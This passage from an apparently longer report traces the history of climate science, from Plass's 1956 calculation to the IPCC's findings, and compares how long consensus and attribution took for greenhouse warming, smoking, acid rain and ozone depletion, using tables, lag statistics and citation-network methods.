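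Gilbert Plass calculated infrared radiation for weapons engineers and worked on the climate as a diversion. He published early results in 1953 and a full calculation in 1956, working through the spectrum point by point and the atmosphere layer by layer. Plass (1956), in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3.6°C and halving it would cool the surface by 3.8°C, if nothing else changed. His doubling figure is close to modern estimates partly by luck, because he overestimated the direct effect of the gas but left out the extra water vapour that would amplify it.

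Plass also estimated that industry was warming the Earth by 1.1°C a century and warned of "a serious problem to future generations", so the working dates start with him. His warning was mild because he thought the problem lay several centuries away and, like Arrhenius, he was mainly interested in the ice ages. In *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*, a popular article published in American Scientist the same year, he acknowledged that the carbon dioxide theory had recently had "relatively few adherents".

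Other experts thought, with some reason, that his numbers were too crude to rely on. But after his work, scientists could no longer reject greenhouse warming just by pointing to the spectrum of water vapour.

### What removed the ocean objection

Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. Coal and oil are so old that all their carbon-14 has decayed, so burning them should dilute the carbon-14 in the atmosphere. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess found this dilution in the wood of trees that had grown over the previous century. This showed that fossil carbon was reaching the air, but he found so little of it that he thought the oceans were absorbing most of it.

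Suess then worked with Roger Revelle, the oceanographer who directed the Scripps Institution in California. They calculated that the sea takes up a typical molecule of carbon dioxide within about ten years, which at first seemed to confirm that it would remove the surplus. But Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much of the gas it can keep. Much of the carbon dioxide that dissolves reacts with carbonate:

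CO₂ + CO₃²⁻ + H₂O → 2HCO₃⁻.

Surface seawater has a limited supply of carbonate to react with carbon dioxide. As the reaction uses up the carbonate, the water becomes more acidic and more of the gas returns to the air. A 10% rise in the air's carbon dioxide therefore raises the total carbon dissolved in surface water by only about 1%.

The air and the surface layer of the ocean hold roughly equal amounts of carbon. If industry adds 100 tons, they would each gain 50 tons if not for the water's chemical resistance to absorbing carbon. Because of that resistance, the air gains ten times as much as the surface water, or about 91 tons compared with 9. The deep ocean can absorb much more, but its water takes hundreds of years to circulate.

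Revelle and Suess published this in 1957 without seeing how much it mattered. They assumed that emissions would stay constant, and predicted that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries at most 40% above its starting level. Most readers missed the point, which was buried in the calculations. Callendar cited the paper in 1958 but still admitted he could not understand why the oceans were absorbing so little.

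Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained the chemistry clearly in 1959. Assuming that industry would keep growing, they calculated that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25% by 2000. Bolin later led Sweden's study of acid rain.

### Keeling's measurements

All of this implied that carbon dioxide should be rising, but nobody had reliable measurements. A Scandinavian group set up 15 stations in the mid-1950s and got readings that differed by up to a factor of two between stations. Leading experts concluded that detecting a trend would take many stations and many years.

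Charles David Keeling thought that most of the variation in carbon dioxide measurements came from poor methods and badly chosen sites. Revelle and Suess hired him, and in the late 1950s he began measuring with new infrared instruments in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. In 1960, with only two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the carbon dioxide level was rising about as fast as expected if the oceans were not removing most of the emissions.

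The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 by 1979. That increase amounts to 42 billion tons of carbon, equal to more than half of the 78 billion tons in the fuel people burned over the same period. Clearing forests released an unknown amount as well, so the oceans and the remaining plants must have absorbed more than the difference of 36 billion tons, but they were plainly not absorbing everything.

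Keeling's record was the decisive evidence that people were changing the atmosphere, the first half of the greenhouse claim, but it could not show how much the change would warm the Earth.

In 1965, Revelle led the work on carbon dioxide for the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Keeling took part. The advisers thought that by 2000 the increase in carbon dioxide might be large enough to change the climate measurably, perhaps markedly. But they could only estimate that 25% more carbon dioxide would warm the surface by between 0.6 and 4°C, depending on what happened to water vapour. The only response they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans.

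### How much warming?

Their wide range came from work by the German meteorologist Fritz Möller. He had found in 1963 that doubling carbon dioxide could raise the temperature by about 10°C if the air kept the same *relative humidity* as it warmed, meaning that it stayed equally close to saturation. A small increase in cloud could cancel the warming completely, and such erratic results made the approach look doubtful.

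In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory in Princeton, found the fault in Möller's work: he had balanced only the heat entering and leaving the ground. They instead balanced the heat for a whole column of air, from the surface to the stratosphere, and let rising air carry heat upward whenever the lower layers became too warm. Callendar's critics had complained in 1938 that he left this process out.

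In their model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3°C if the amount of water vapour stayed fixed, and by about 2.4°C if relative humidity stayed fixed. The added water vapour therefore nearly doubled the warming without causing a runaway effect. The model also produced a colder stratosphere, which later became an important test of the theory. It treated the atmosphere as a single column, so it couldn't represent winds, oceans or ice, but in 1975 Manabe and Wetherald published a three-dimensional model that warmed by about 3°C for the same doubling.

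Many climatologists were still unconvinced. The Northern Hemisphere had been cooling since the 1940s, while carbon dioxide rose. Hubert Lamb, who compiled historical climate records, pointed out that the theory could not explain the large climate shifts since medieval times that he had found. Others argued that smoke and sulphate particles from industry would reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Helmut Landsberg expected at most 2°C of warming over 400 years, which he did not consider catastrophic. But J. S. Sawyer predicted in 1972 that the world would warm by 0.6°C by 2000, and he was about right.

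### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the predictions of warming were sound. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, including Bolin and Arakawa, met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, covers only what would happen to the climate if carbon dioxide rose by a known amount. It leaves out how much fuel people would burn and how warming would affect society.

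They started with the direct effect. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping from the lower atmosphere by about 4 watts per square metre, a figure they trusted to within 25%. The Earth then warms until it radiates those 4 watts away. If *λ* is the extra heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming, the eventual warming is

Δ*T* = 4/*λ*.

With no other changes, *λ* is about 3.8 watts per square metre per degree, and the warming is about 1°C. Extra water vapour traps some of that heat, which lowers *λ* to around 2 and doubles the warming. Melting snow and ice lower *λ* a little further, and clouds could raise or lower it. An upper limit on the warming is hard to set because, when *λ* is already low, a small drop in it adds a lot of warming. Lowering *λ* from 1.3 to 0.9 raises the warming from 3.1°C to 4.4°C.

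The more realistic models gave 2 to 3.5°C of warming. The panel put the most probable figure near 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which was wider than the spread of the models. The wider range was sensible because all the models could have shared the same mistakes, as the ozone models did. The panel also looked for any process that might cancel the warming and found none.

The panel was agreeing on a prediction, since nobody had yet detected the warming. If each doubling adds 3°C, the rise that Keeling had measured would eventually produce

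3 × log₂(334/314) ≈ 0.27°C,

and less than that would have shown up by 1979, because the oceans take so long to heat. Ordinary differences between one year and the next could hide a change of this size. Charney and his colleagues thought the oceans might delay the warming by decades, and that people might get no clear sign until a considerable change was already unavoidable.

Charney's group has the better claim to the first assessed consensus because it tested the models instead of relying on them and gave a range that later assessments could check. But the consensus could fairly be dated two years earlier, to a 1977 National Research Council committee under Revelle. That committee concluded that the prospect of man-made climate change "must be taken seriously", as the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* put it, and thought the effects might become the main limit on energy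 production from fossil fuels.

But the Charney study was rather informal. According to Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, the Academy's own Climate Research Board complained that October of "hurried and irregular procedures" and did not want the report treated as its official position. Many climate scientists also doubted that the models represented the real world well enough. The Academy therefore ordered a follow-up, and in 1982 a second panel reached the same range.

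The estimate has held up well. Over the 40 years after the Woods Hole meeting, carbon dioxide rose by 21% and the Earth warmed by 0.66°C. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* equates this to about 2.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This is only a rough check, because other greenhouse gases added to the warming, while industrial particles and the slow response of the oceans limited it.

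### The 1983 report and its historians

In 1980 Congress asked the Academy for a comprehensive study that went beyond the physics, because President Carter planned to make liquid fuel from coal, which would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil. William Nierenberg, who had succeeded Revelle as director of Scripps and later chaired the White House's acid rain panel, led the committee. Its members included Revelle and two economists.

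The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) kept Charney's range. A chapter on detection reviewed a century of temperatures. The Northern Hemisphere had warmed until the 1940s, cooled until the mid-1970s and then apparently started to warm again. It was about 0.5°C warmer in the 1970s than in the 1880s. When several researchers tried to subtract the effects of volcanoes and the Sun, a trend resembling the predicted one became clearer. But others had explained the same record quite differently. The chapter concluded that nobody could yet confirm any warming from carbon dioxide.

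In 1961 Callendar compared temperature trends around the world with his theory and found some discrepancies, such as much weaker warming in the south. The contributors suggested that he might have announced that he had detected the warming if he had had the models of 1983, which could explain these discrepancies. Later in 1961, J. Murray Mitchell showed that the world had been cooling during the 1950s. The contributors wrote that, "perhaps quite fortunate[ly]," no consensus had formed before this came out.

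Historians disagree about how Nierenberg ran the committee. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree on the need for action. In their account, he wrote a summary that played down the physical scientists' concerns and gave more weight to the economists, who expected people to adapt. They also suspected him of political motives because he had served on President Reagan's transition team.

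Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel rejected this. The Academy chose Nierenberg while Carter was still president, and it included economists because Congress had asked about economic effects. They found no sign of a struggle over the conclusions in the minutes they examined, and they thought it unlikely that so many distinguished scientists had signed a report they disagreed with. They also pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency, which made more alarming projections that year, also saw no possibility of changing energy policy in the short term.

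The first of these three authors is Nierenberg's son, so had a personal interest in the answer, but the evidence about the appointment and the economists is strong. The signatures are weaker evidence, because scientists often sign joint summaries whose emphasis they would not have chosen. Both sides accept that the committee expected substantial warming. They disagree about whether scientists in 1983 thought it was urgent, so the dispute does not affect the date of the first assessed consensus.

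### How long does a trend take to show?

Whether anyone can detect warming depends on how fast it is and how much temperatures vary without it. Suppose that the world warms by *b* degrees a year and that ordinary years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of *s*. After *t* years the warming is *bt*. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a year lands more than 2*s* from the average only about 5% of the time, so the trend starts to stand out when

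*bt* = 2*s*, or *t* = 2*s*/*b*.

With warming of 0.02°C a year and a standard deviation of 0.15°C,

*t* = 2 × 0.15/0.02 = 15 years.

This estimate is too optimistic because it treats each year's temperature as independent of the last. The oceans also warm and cool the air over decades, so warm years tend to follow one another. If these slower swings have a standard deviation of 0.2°C and are independent of the yearly scatter, the combined standard deviation is √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25°C, and the wait grows to 25 years.

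Slow temperature swings can also look like a trend. A swing that goes 0.1°C above and below average every 60 years changes the temperature by up to 2π × 0.1/60, or about 0.01°C, a year. For a decade or two, it could increase a trend of 0.02°C a year by half or hide half of it. A century of thermometer readings covers fewer than two such cycles, so researchers have to estimate slow variation partly from models and older evidence such as tree rings.

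The modern warming began in the mid-1970s, so it had lasted 15 years by around 1990 and 25 years by around 2000. Plass and Revelle had both expected the warming to become visible around the turn of the century.

Some scientists announced human-caused warming before it was widely accepted. In June 1988 James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many of his colleagues thought he was going beyond the evidence. Bert Bolin became the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year, and people have since proposed the panel as a model for assessing AI.

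### What the IPCC concluded

| Year | Finding, partly in the IPCC's words | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming is "of the same magnitude as natural climate variability" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Most warming of the last 50 years is "likely" due to greenhouse gases | 66 to 90% |
| 2007 | Most warming since the mid-20th century is "very likely" due to greenhouse gases | Over 90% |
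| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Stated as fact |

In 1990 the IPCC expected that clear detection would take another decade or more. This report uses 1995 as its working date for attribution, when the IPCC cautiously affirmed some human influence without saying how much of the warming people had caused. The date would be 2001 if the standard were a finding about most of the warming. That is also when, according to the American Institute of Physics, climate scientists announced a clear detection.

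The findings differ in content as well as certainty. The 2021 statement is more certain than the 2013 one partly because it makes a weaker claim, that people have warmed the Earth rather than that they caused most of the warming. The 2021 assessment also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, the same as Charney's. It had taken 42 years to improve substantially on his range.

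### Warm below, cold above

A rising global average temperature can have many causes, so researchers looked for a pattern that only greenhouse gases would produce. A brighter Sun should warm the whole atmosphere, whereas extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, where it mainly helps the air radiate heat to space. By 1995 Benjamin Santer and others had compared such patterns in weather-balloon records with model output and found a similarity that natural variation was unlikely to explain. The match improved when the models included sulphate particles from burning coal and oil. These particles also helped explain why the world had warmed less than expected from carbon dioxide alone.

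CFCs had also been cooling the stratosphere by destroying ozone, which complicated the pattern. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that ozone loss was the main cause of cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1979 and the mid-1990s. Cooling higher up is better evidence for carbon dioxide. The signal there is large and natural variation is small, so detection takes much less time than at the ground. Santer and his colleagues calculated in 2025 that scientists with modern instruments in 1860 could have detected the cooling of the upper stratosphere by about 1885.

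### The satellites that showed little warming

For years the best argument against this pattern came from satellites. Since late 1978, they had measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, whose strength depends on temperature. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy reported no obvious temperature trend in the lower atmosphere over the first ten years of satellite data. By 1995 their record showed a slight cooling of 0.05°C a decade, while thermometers at the surface showed warming. This was a serious problem because models predicted that the lower atmosphere would warm at least as fast as the surface.

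The satellites measure temperature indirectly, and small changes in their orbits can look like changes in the climate. Spencer and Christy isolated the lower atmosphere by comparing views at different angles. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually lowers a satellite, which changes its viewing angles. In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that this had created a false cooling. Correcting for it changed the trend up to 1995 from −0.05 to +0.07°C a decade. Spencer and Christy accepted the effect but found other errors that partly offset it, so their trend rose by less.

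The satellites also drifted, passing over each place a little later in the day every year. A satellite whose pass shifts from early afternoon towards evening will record cooling even when the climate stays the same. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that Spencer and Christy had applied their correction for this drift in the wrong direction in the tropics. Fixing the mistake raised their warming trend from about 0.09 to 0.12°C a decade. Mears and Wentz's own analysis gave 0.19°C, close to the warming at the surface.

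A US government assessment, with Christy among its lead authors, concluded in 2006 that the global discrepancy no longer existed, although in most models the air high over the tropics still warmed faster than measurements showed. The correction came too late to have influenced the IPCC's findings of 1995 and 2001. By 2001 the panel had other reasons to think people were responsible, but the satellite data remained a reasonable basis for doubt until 2005.

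### Heat in the ocean

Ocean measurements tested another possible explanation, that the air had warmed because heat moved into it from the sea. This happens for a year or so during El Niño, when warm water spreads across the tropical Pacific. If such a transfer had caused the warming, the ocean should have lost heat.

In 2000 Sydney Levitus and his colleagues published an analysis of millions of temperature readings that ships had taken at different depths. They found that the top 3,000 metres of the ocean had gained about 2 × 10²³ joules of heat between the mid-1950s and the mid-1990s. This had warmed the water by an average of 0.06°C, but the same heat would have warmed the whole atmosphere by about 40°C. The air had warmed too, so it could not have supplied the heat. The Earth had to be absorbing more energy from the sun than it sent back to space, as the greenhouse theory predicted.

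The readings were sparse in the Southern Ocean and at great depths, so the exact total was uncertain. From the early 2000s, thousands of drifting robotic floats filled many of the gaps and showed that the ocean was still gaining heat. Their measurements also confirmed that Charney's panel was right to worry that the ocean would delay warming, since it has absorbed about 90% of the extra energy.

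## How long were the four lags, and how much do they depend on the dates chosen?

Subtracting the working dates from one another gives the lags for all four hazards:

| Years from first credible warning | Smoking | Acid rain | Ozone | Greenhouse warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To first assessed consensus | 18 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| To attribution finding | 25 | 22 | 14 | 39 |

By both measures, the lag was shortest for ozone depletion and longest for greenhouse warming. A good part of the wait came after the first panel reported. An attribution finding took another 7 years for smoking, 12 for ozone, 13 for acid rain and 16 for greenhouse warming.

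These figures look more exact than they are, because a historian could reasonably dispute most of the dates behind them.

### Starting from the earliest suggestion

The biggest change comes from starting the clock at the first time anyone suggested the idea:

| | Earliest suggestion | Years to first assessed consensus | Years to attribution finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1898 | 59 | 66 |
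| Acid rain | 1872 | 105 | 118 |
| Ozone | 1974 | 2 | 14 |
| Greenhouse warming | 1896 | 83 | 99 |

Acid rain has now replaced greenhouse warming as the hazard with the longest lag. But 96 of its 105 years had passed before Odén's report, so the figure mostly measures how long scientists neglected the subject. The figure also depends on how thoroughly historians have searched for early warnings. Counting from Smith's first report on Manchester's rain, in 1852, would add 20 years.

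The ozone lag is the same whether it is counted from the earliest suggestion or the first credible warning, because Molina and Rowland's paper was both. Nobody could have suggested the hazard in the nineteenth century, since CFCs did not come into use until around 1930.

### Other defensible dates

A fairer test keeps the rule for a credible warning and changes only the dates that are in real doubt. The smoking lag could start in 1950 if Müller's study was too small and too open to bias to count. The acid rain lag could start as early as 1955, with Gorham's work. The end dates could also move, and the table gives the shortest and longest lags these choices allow.

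| | Alternative dates | Years to first assessed consensus | Years to attribution finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Warning 1950; attribution 1957 | 7 to 18 | 7 to 25 |
| Acid rain | Warning 1955; attribution 1986 | 9 to 22 | 18 to 35 |
| Ozone | Attribution 1989 | 2 | 14 to 15 |
| Greenhouse warming | Warning 1957; consensus 1965 or 1977; attribution 2001 | 8 to 23 | 38 to 45 |

Ozone depletion had the shortest lag to a first assessed consensus, whichever dates are used. Even counting from the 1971 warning about supersonic aircraft, its lag was 5 years, while the lag for every other hazard was at least 7. Greenhouse warming always had the longest lag to an attribution finding, though with some dates it was only three years longer than acid rain's.

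The other rankings are much less secure. By the working dates, smoking took twice as long as acid rain to reach a first assessed consensus, but it was quicker than acid rain if its lag is measured from 1950. Ozone is no longer the quickest to reach an attribution finding if the smoking lag is measured from 1950 to 1957.

Whether greenhouse warming was the slowest to reach a first assessed consensus depends mainly on whether the 1965 report to the US president counts as one. There are two possible start dates for smoking, two for acid rain and three possible end dates for greenhouse warming. Of the twelve combinations, greenhouse warming has the longest lag in six and ties with acid rain at nine years in one. The combinations are not equally plausible, and the 1965 report was a broad review of pollution, but the ranking is too sensitive to the choice of dates to support much of an argument.

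A later starting date could also shorten the greenhouse lags. Faragó places the crucial work on the human causes of acid rain, ozone loss and greenhouse warming in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and quotes Keeling's 1970 warning that people in the next century might "face the threat of climatic change" from fossil fuels. Starting in 1970 would cut the greenhouse lags to 9 and 25 years, about the same as those for acid rain. Plass's 1956 paper meets the rule for a credible warning, so 1956 is the better date here. But someone who thinks a warning needs reliable measurements, not just a calculation, would have a reason to prefer 1970.

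### Measuring consensus from citations

All these end points come from panel reports, whose timing depends on when somebody decides to appoint a panel. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman designed the citation method in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* to date agreement without panels. They assumed that scientists in a divided field mostly cite their own side.

The method starts with a keyword search for papers on a question, such as whether sunlight causes cancer. The researchers take the papers from a limited span of years and draw a network in which each citation is a link. A computer then searches for groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite outsiders. The *modularity* of the network, *Q*, measures how sharply it splits into these groups:

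*Q* = (*e*₁ − *a*₁²) + (*e*₂ − *a*₂²) + … + (*e*ₙ − *a*ₙ²).

Here *e*₁ is the share of all citations that link two papers in group 1. Every citation has two ends, a citing paper and a cited one, and *a*₁ is the share of these ends that fall in group 1. If papers cited each other at random, about *a*₁² of all citations would link two papers in group 1, so *Q* measures the excess of within-group citations over chance.

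Suppose there are two groups, each with half the citation ends. By chance, 0.5² + 0.5², or half, of the citations would fall within the groups. If all of them do, *Q* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only 55% do, *Q* is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of teaching slides on the method, uses these two values to illustrate rivalry and consensus, respectively.

The researchers repeat the calculation for later spans of years and adjust for the growing number of papers, because modularity also depends on the size of the network. They treat a score that falls and then stays low as the sign of consensus. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to read the papers or decide who is right.

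On climate change, the score started high, dropped sharply and stayed low. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* (2015), scientists settled the main question in the early 1990s. They then moved on to narrower questions, such as how clouds behave in a warmer climate. Shwed and Bearman call this pattern a spiral. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) places the IPCC's 1995 report just after the sharp drop. This somewhat supports using 1995 as the attribution date, and it makes the IPCC's 2007 report look late.

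Smoking followed a different course, which Shwed and Bearman call cyclical. Division in the literature rose and fell for decades, and the first Surgeon General's report came out before the score had settled. The literature divided again in the 1970s, which surprised the researchers. According to a project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, Shwed interviewed the scientists whose work had produced this division and found that they had been trying to develop a safer cigarette.

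Taken at face value, these results would mean that greenhouse warming was no longer the slowest case. If agreement on smoking came only after the 1970s, the lag from 1939 was at least 40 years, compared with about 35 for greenhouse warming, from 1956 to the early 1990s.

The division of the 1970s was probably not about whether smoking causes cancer, though. People trying to make a less dangerous cigarette have presumably accepted that ordinary ones are dangerous. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, found that this work on safer cigarettes, a collaboration between scientists and the tobacco industry, helped lead researchers to discover the hazards of passive smoking. That sounds more like a new line of research than an old dispute reopening. According to The Conversation, however, the industry prolonged the debate by paying for biased studies. Both accounts could be true of different papers,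 and the modularity score cannot distinguish between them.

### What the critics said

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) made a more general version of this objection in *Detecting communities through network data*. Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as friendly, but scientists also cite papers to attack them. When Bruggeman and his colleagues extended the method to count hostile citations as negative links, even a small proportion of them changed the groups significantly. They also doubted that two sets of papers must disagree just because they don't cite each other. They thought the groups found by the original method were specialised subfields, not opposing camps.

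Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that the critics had misunderstood what the groups were for. They also pointed out that somebody has to judge which citations are hostile, which brings back the expert opinion they had designed the method to avoid.

They were right about the drawback of the proposed fix, but a method can avoid expert judgement and still measure the wrong thing. Research on HIV gives some reason to worry about this. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, using networks of papers that share references. The score rose over the two decades as research communities became more separate. It also fell abruptly after the journals began labelling articles by discipline, a change that seems unlikely to have settled any scientific dispute.

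The choice of papers can also change the date. When adams and Light applied the method to research on the children of same-sex parents, a keyword search picked up many irrelevant papers. Consensus appeared to come later when they narrowed the search towards papers that experts had cited on the question, though the results of all the versions matched from the late 1990s on.

Citation patterns are therefore most useful for checking a date that other evidence supports, such as the IPCC's date of 1995. They are too ambiguous to justify dating the acceptance of smoking's dangers to the 1980s, when British and American panels had already affirmed those dangers in 1957.

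### When governments acted

Other histories of early warnings, including the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes, follow each case past scientific consensus to action, which can give a very different lag for the same hazard.

The lag for asbestos, one of the Agency's cases, depends heavily on the end point chosen. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. An official inquiry confirmed in 1930 that the dust scars the lungs, and Britain required factories to control it the next year. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The lag was 32 years to the official finding and 101 years to the full ban.

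The Agency's second volume, from 2013, presents the cases as evidence of how much harm can come from neglecting the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before the proof is complete. Its tobacco chapter concentrates on how the industry disputed the evidence about second-hand smoke. The claim that second-hand smoke is harmful came later than the claim about smokers themselves, so its history can't be added to the smoking lag.

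For these four hazards, whether scientific agreement came before or after action depends on what counts as action. Several treaties began as general promises and gained binding limits years later.

| | First treaty, without binding limits | First major binding restriction | Attribution finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | None | 1965: Britain bans cigarette advertising on television | 1964 |
| Acid rain | 1979: Geneva convention on air pollution that crosses borders | 1985: 30% cut in sulphur emissions | 1990 |
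| Ozone | 1985: Vienna convention | 1978: United States bans most CFC aerosols | 1988 |
| Greenhouse warming | 1992: UN climate convention | 1997: Kyoto Protocol | 1995 |

Governments imposed binding restrictions ten years before the attribution finding for ozone and five years before the one for acid rain. The Montreal Protocol also preceded the ozone finding, by six months. If the acid rain finding is dated to 1986, the sulphur agreement still came a year before it. But Britain and the United States, two of the countries with the most to cut, did not sign the agreement and waited for more evidence.

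On greenhouse warming, governments promised to act three years before the IPCC's 1995 finding and accepted binding limits two years after it. If the finding is dated to 2001 instead, both steps came before it. Some countries acted earlier on their own, such as Finland, which introduced a carbon tax in 1990.

Smoking is the only one of the four cases where binding action clearly came after the attribution finding. The gap was one year using the working dates, or eight if the finding is dated to 1957. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a global treaty until 2003.

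Every restriction in the table came after the first assessed consensus, by 2 years for ozone, 8 each for smoking and acid rain, and 18 for greenhouse warming. Two of the four cases fit the idea that governments need a panel to agree on the mechanism but not to attribute the damage, which isn't enough to establish a rule.

Governments have also settled a pollution dispute with less theory than any of these panels wanted. Faragó describes a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged the neighbouring part of the United States from the 1920s. The two countries went to arbitration, and the arbitrators decided the case without any deep analysis of how the pollution travelled. They wanted "clear and convincing evidence" of serious injury, which was much easier to provide for a single smelter near the border than for chimneys across a continent.

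Faragó divides the history of acid rain, ozone and climate change into three phases. By the late 1970s, scientists had identified all three hazards. From then until about 2000, they confirmed the causes while governments built treaties. After that, the acid rain and ozone treaties were working, while climate policy fell further behind what scientists knew. He argues that the acid rain and ozone treaties served as models for the climate treaties, but only for a while.

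The dates support him on the main point. Binding limits came 4 years after the first credible warning for ozone and 17 years after for acid rain, but 41 years after for greenhouse warming. His account is less helpful on whether scientific agreement was slow, because he mostly asks whether policy kept up with that agreement.

### Why not take an average?

The four lags average exactly 25 years to an attribution finding and 13 years to a first assessed consensus, but neither average is very informative.

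The average lag depends on the dates chosen. The average time to a first assessed consensus is 6.5 years using the shortest defensible lag for each hazard, and about 16 years using the longest. Counting from the earliest suggestions raises it to 62 years.

Four numbers this far apart also say very little about a fifth. The lags to an attribution finding have a standard deviation of about 10.4 years. Suppose, generously, that they were a random sample from a normal distribution. With only four cases, the range that should contain the next lag 95% of the time is

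25 ± 3.18 × 10.4 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 25 ± 37 years,

where 3.18 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four. The range runs from 12 years before the warning to 62 years after it. The lower end is impossible, which is a sign that the calculation is asking too much of the data.

The four cases aren't a random sample, because all are famous and all the warnings turned out to be right. A false warning never gets an attribution finding, so it has no lag to include in the average.

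The lags aren't independent either. Faragó notes that monitoring of carbon dioxide, acid rain and ozone all started or expanded around the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of measurements. The post-war boom increased all three kinds of pollution, and the easing of the Cold War in the early 1970s helped governments start talking about them. Some people also worked on more than one of these problems, including Bert Bolin, who worked on both acid rain and greenhouse warming, and William Nierenberg, who led American reviews of both. Anything unusual about atmospheric science in those decades, such as generous funding or better instruments, would have affected three of the four lags at once.

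## Why did some hazards take longer than others?

Ozone depletion and greenhouse warming were *theory-first* hazards, meaning that scientists predicted them from a mechanism before they saw any harm. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone had seen ozone disappear, and Gilbert Plass calculated greenhouse warming while the Northern Hemisphere was cooling. Smoking and acid rain were *harm-first* hazards. Researchers looked for a cause when lung cancer deaths were already rising and fish were disappearing from Scandinavian rivers.

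Sceptics of a theory-first hazard could say that the calculation had left something out, and they were often right. A panel could still endorse the prediction, but nobody could attribute harm to the hazard until some had appeared. With a harm-first hazard, the damage was fairly clear, and people argued about what else might have caused it.

The disputes over smoking and acid rain ended when researchers found comparisons that ruled out other causes. For smoking, they recorded doctors' habits before any of them fell ill, then followed their health. For acid rain, they found lochs that had turned acid before foresters planted the land around them. For hazards predicted from theory before they were observed, researchers first needed better measurements, such as Keeling's of carbon dioxide, to make the prediction credible. They then needed to identify the cause by finding a pattern that other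 causes would not produce, such as a cooling stratosphere above a warming surface.

Ozone depletion began as a predicted hazard, but no model had predicted the Antarctic hole. From 1985, scientists were instead trying to explain an observed harm with several possible causes. They reached an attribution finding in three years, compared with 22 for acid rain and 25 for smoking, so starting from harm doesn't have to be slow. It helped that one possible cause, CFCs, was already well studied.

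### Waiting for the harm to appear

A long delay between exposure and visible harm should slow agreement, and it did for the hazards that were predicted from theory first. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, and the oceans delay warming. Neither the 1976 ozone panel nor the 1979 climate panel had clear damage to attribute. The delay explains at least part of the gap between each report and the attribution finding, which was 12 years for ozone and 16 for climate.

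Lung cancer also takes decades to develop, but most of that delay came before the first warning. By 1950 London's hospitals had many patients who had smoked since their youth. The doctors in Doll and Hill's study had also been smoking for years when they joined, so the study produced results quickly. The delay probably did matter for women, who had taken up cigarettes later than men. The 1964 committee had much less evidence about them.

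Delayed damage doesn't explain why acid rain took so long. Lakes can neutralise acid for decades before their chemistry collapses, but many in southern Scandinavia had passed that point by 1968. The finding that attributed the damage to acid rain still took another 22 years.

### How far the signal stood out

Greenhouse warming had the longest wait for attribution, largely because the Earth warmed so slowly, by about 0.85°C between 1880 and 2012. A trend that slow can take 25 years or more to emerge from natural swings in temperature. In 1909 the Hungarian meteorologist Zsigmond Róna had already asked whether anyone would be able to detect a change in climate of one degree in a century (quoted in Faragó's history). The ozone hole had a shorter wait, which fits this explanation, because half of the October ozone over Halley had gone, far more than ordinary variation could cause.

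Acid rain partly fits the explanation that weak signals delay consensus, since only about 4% of the lakes in the American survey were acidic, and some of those were naturally so. Smoking fits it poorly, because most doctors remained unconvinced even after Doll and Hill found roughly a fourteenfold risk in 1950, an enormous signal by the standards of epidemiology.

Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because the experts, the date and the suspected cause stay the same. In both the smoking and ozone cases, experts accepted the larger effects first. The 1964 committee accepted smoking as a cause of the two cancers with pooled odds ratios above 4 but not the two with ratios below 2.5, although smoking causes all four. The 1989 ozone assessment reached a firm conclusion about the huge loss over Antarctica but not about the decline of a few percent further north. Missing chemistry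 in the models contributed to the hesitation about the smaller decline, so the ozone comparison is weaker evidence about effect size than the smoking one.

### Whether anyone had been measuring

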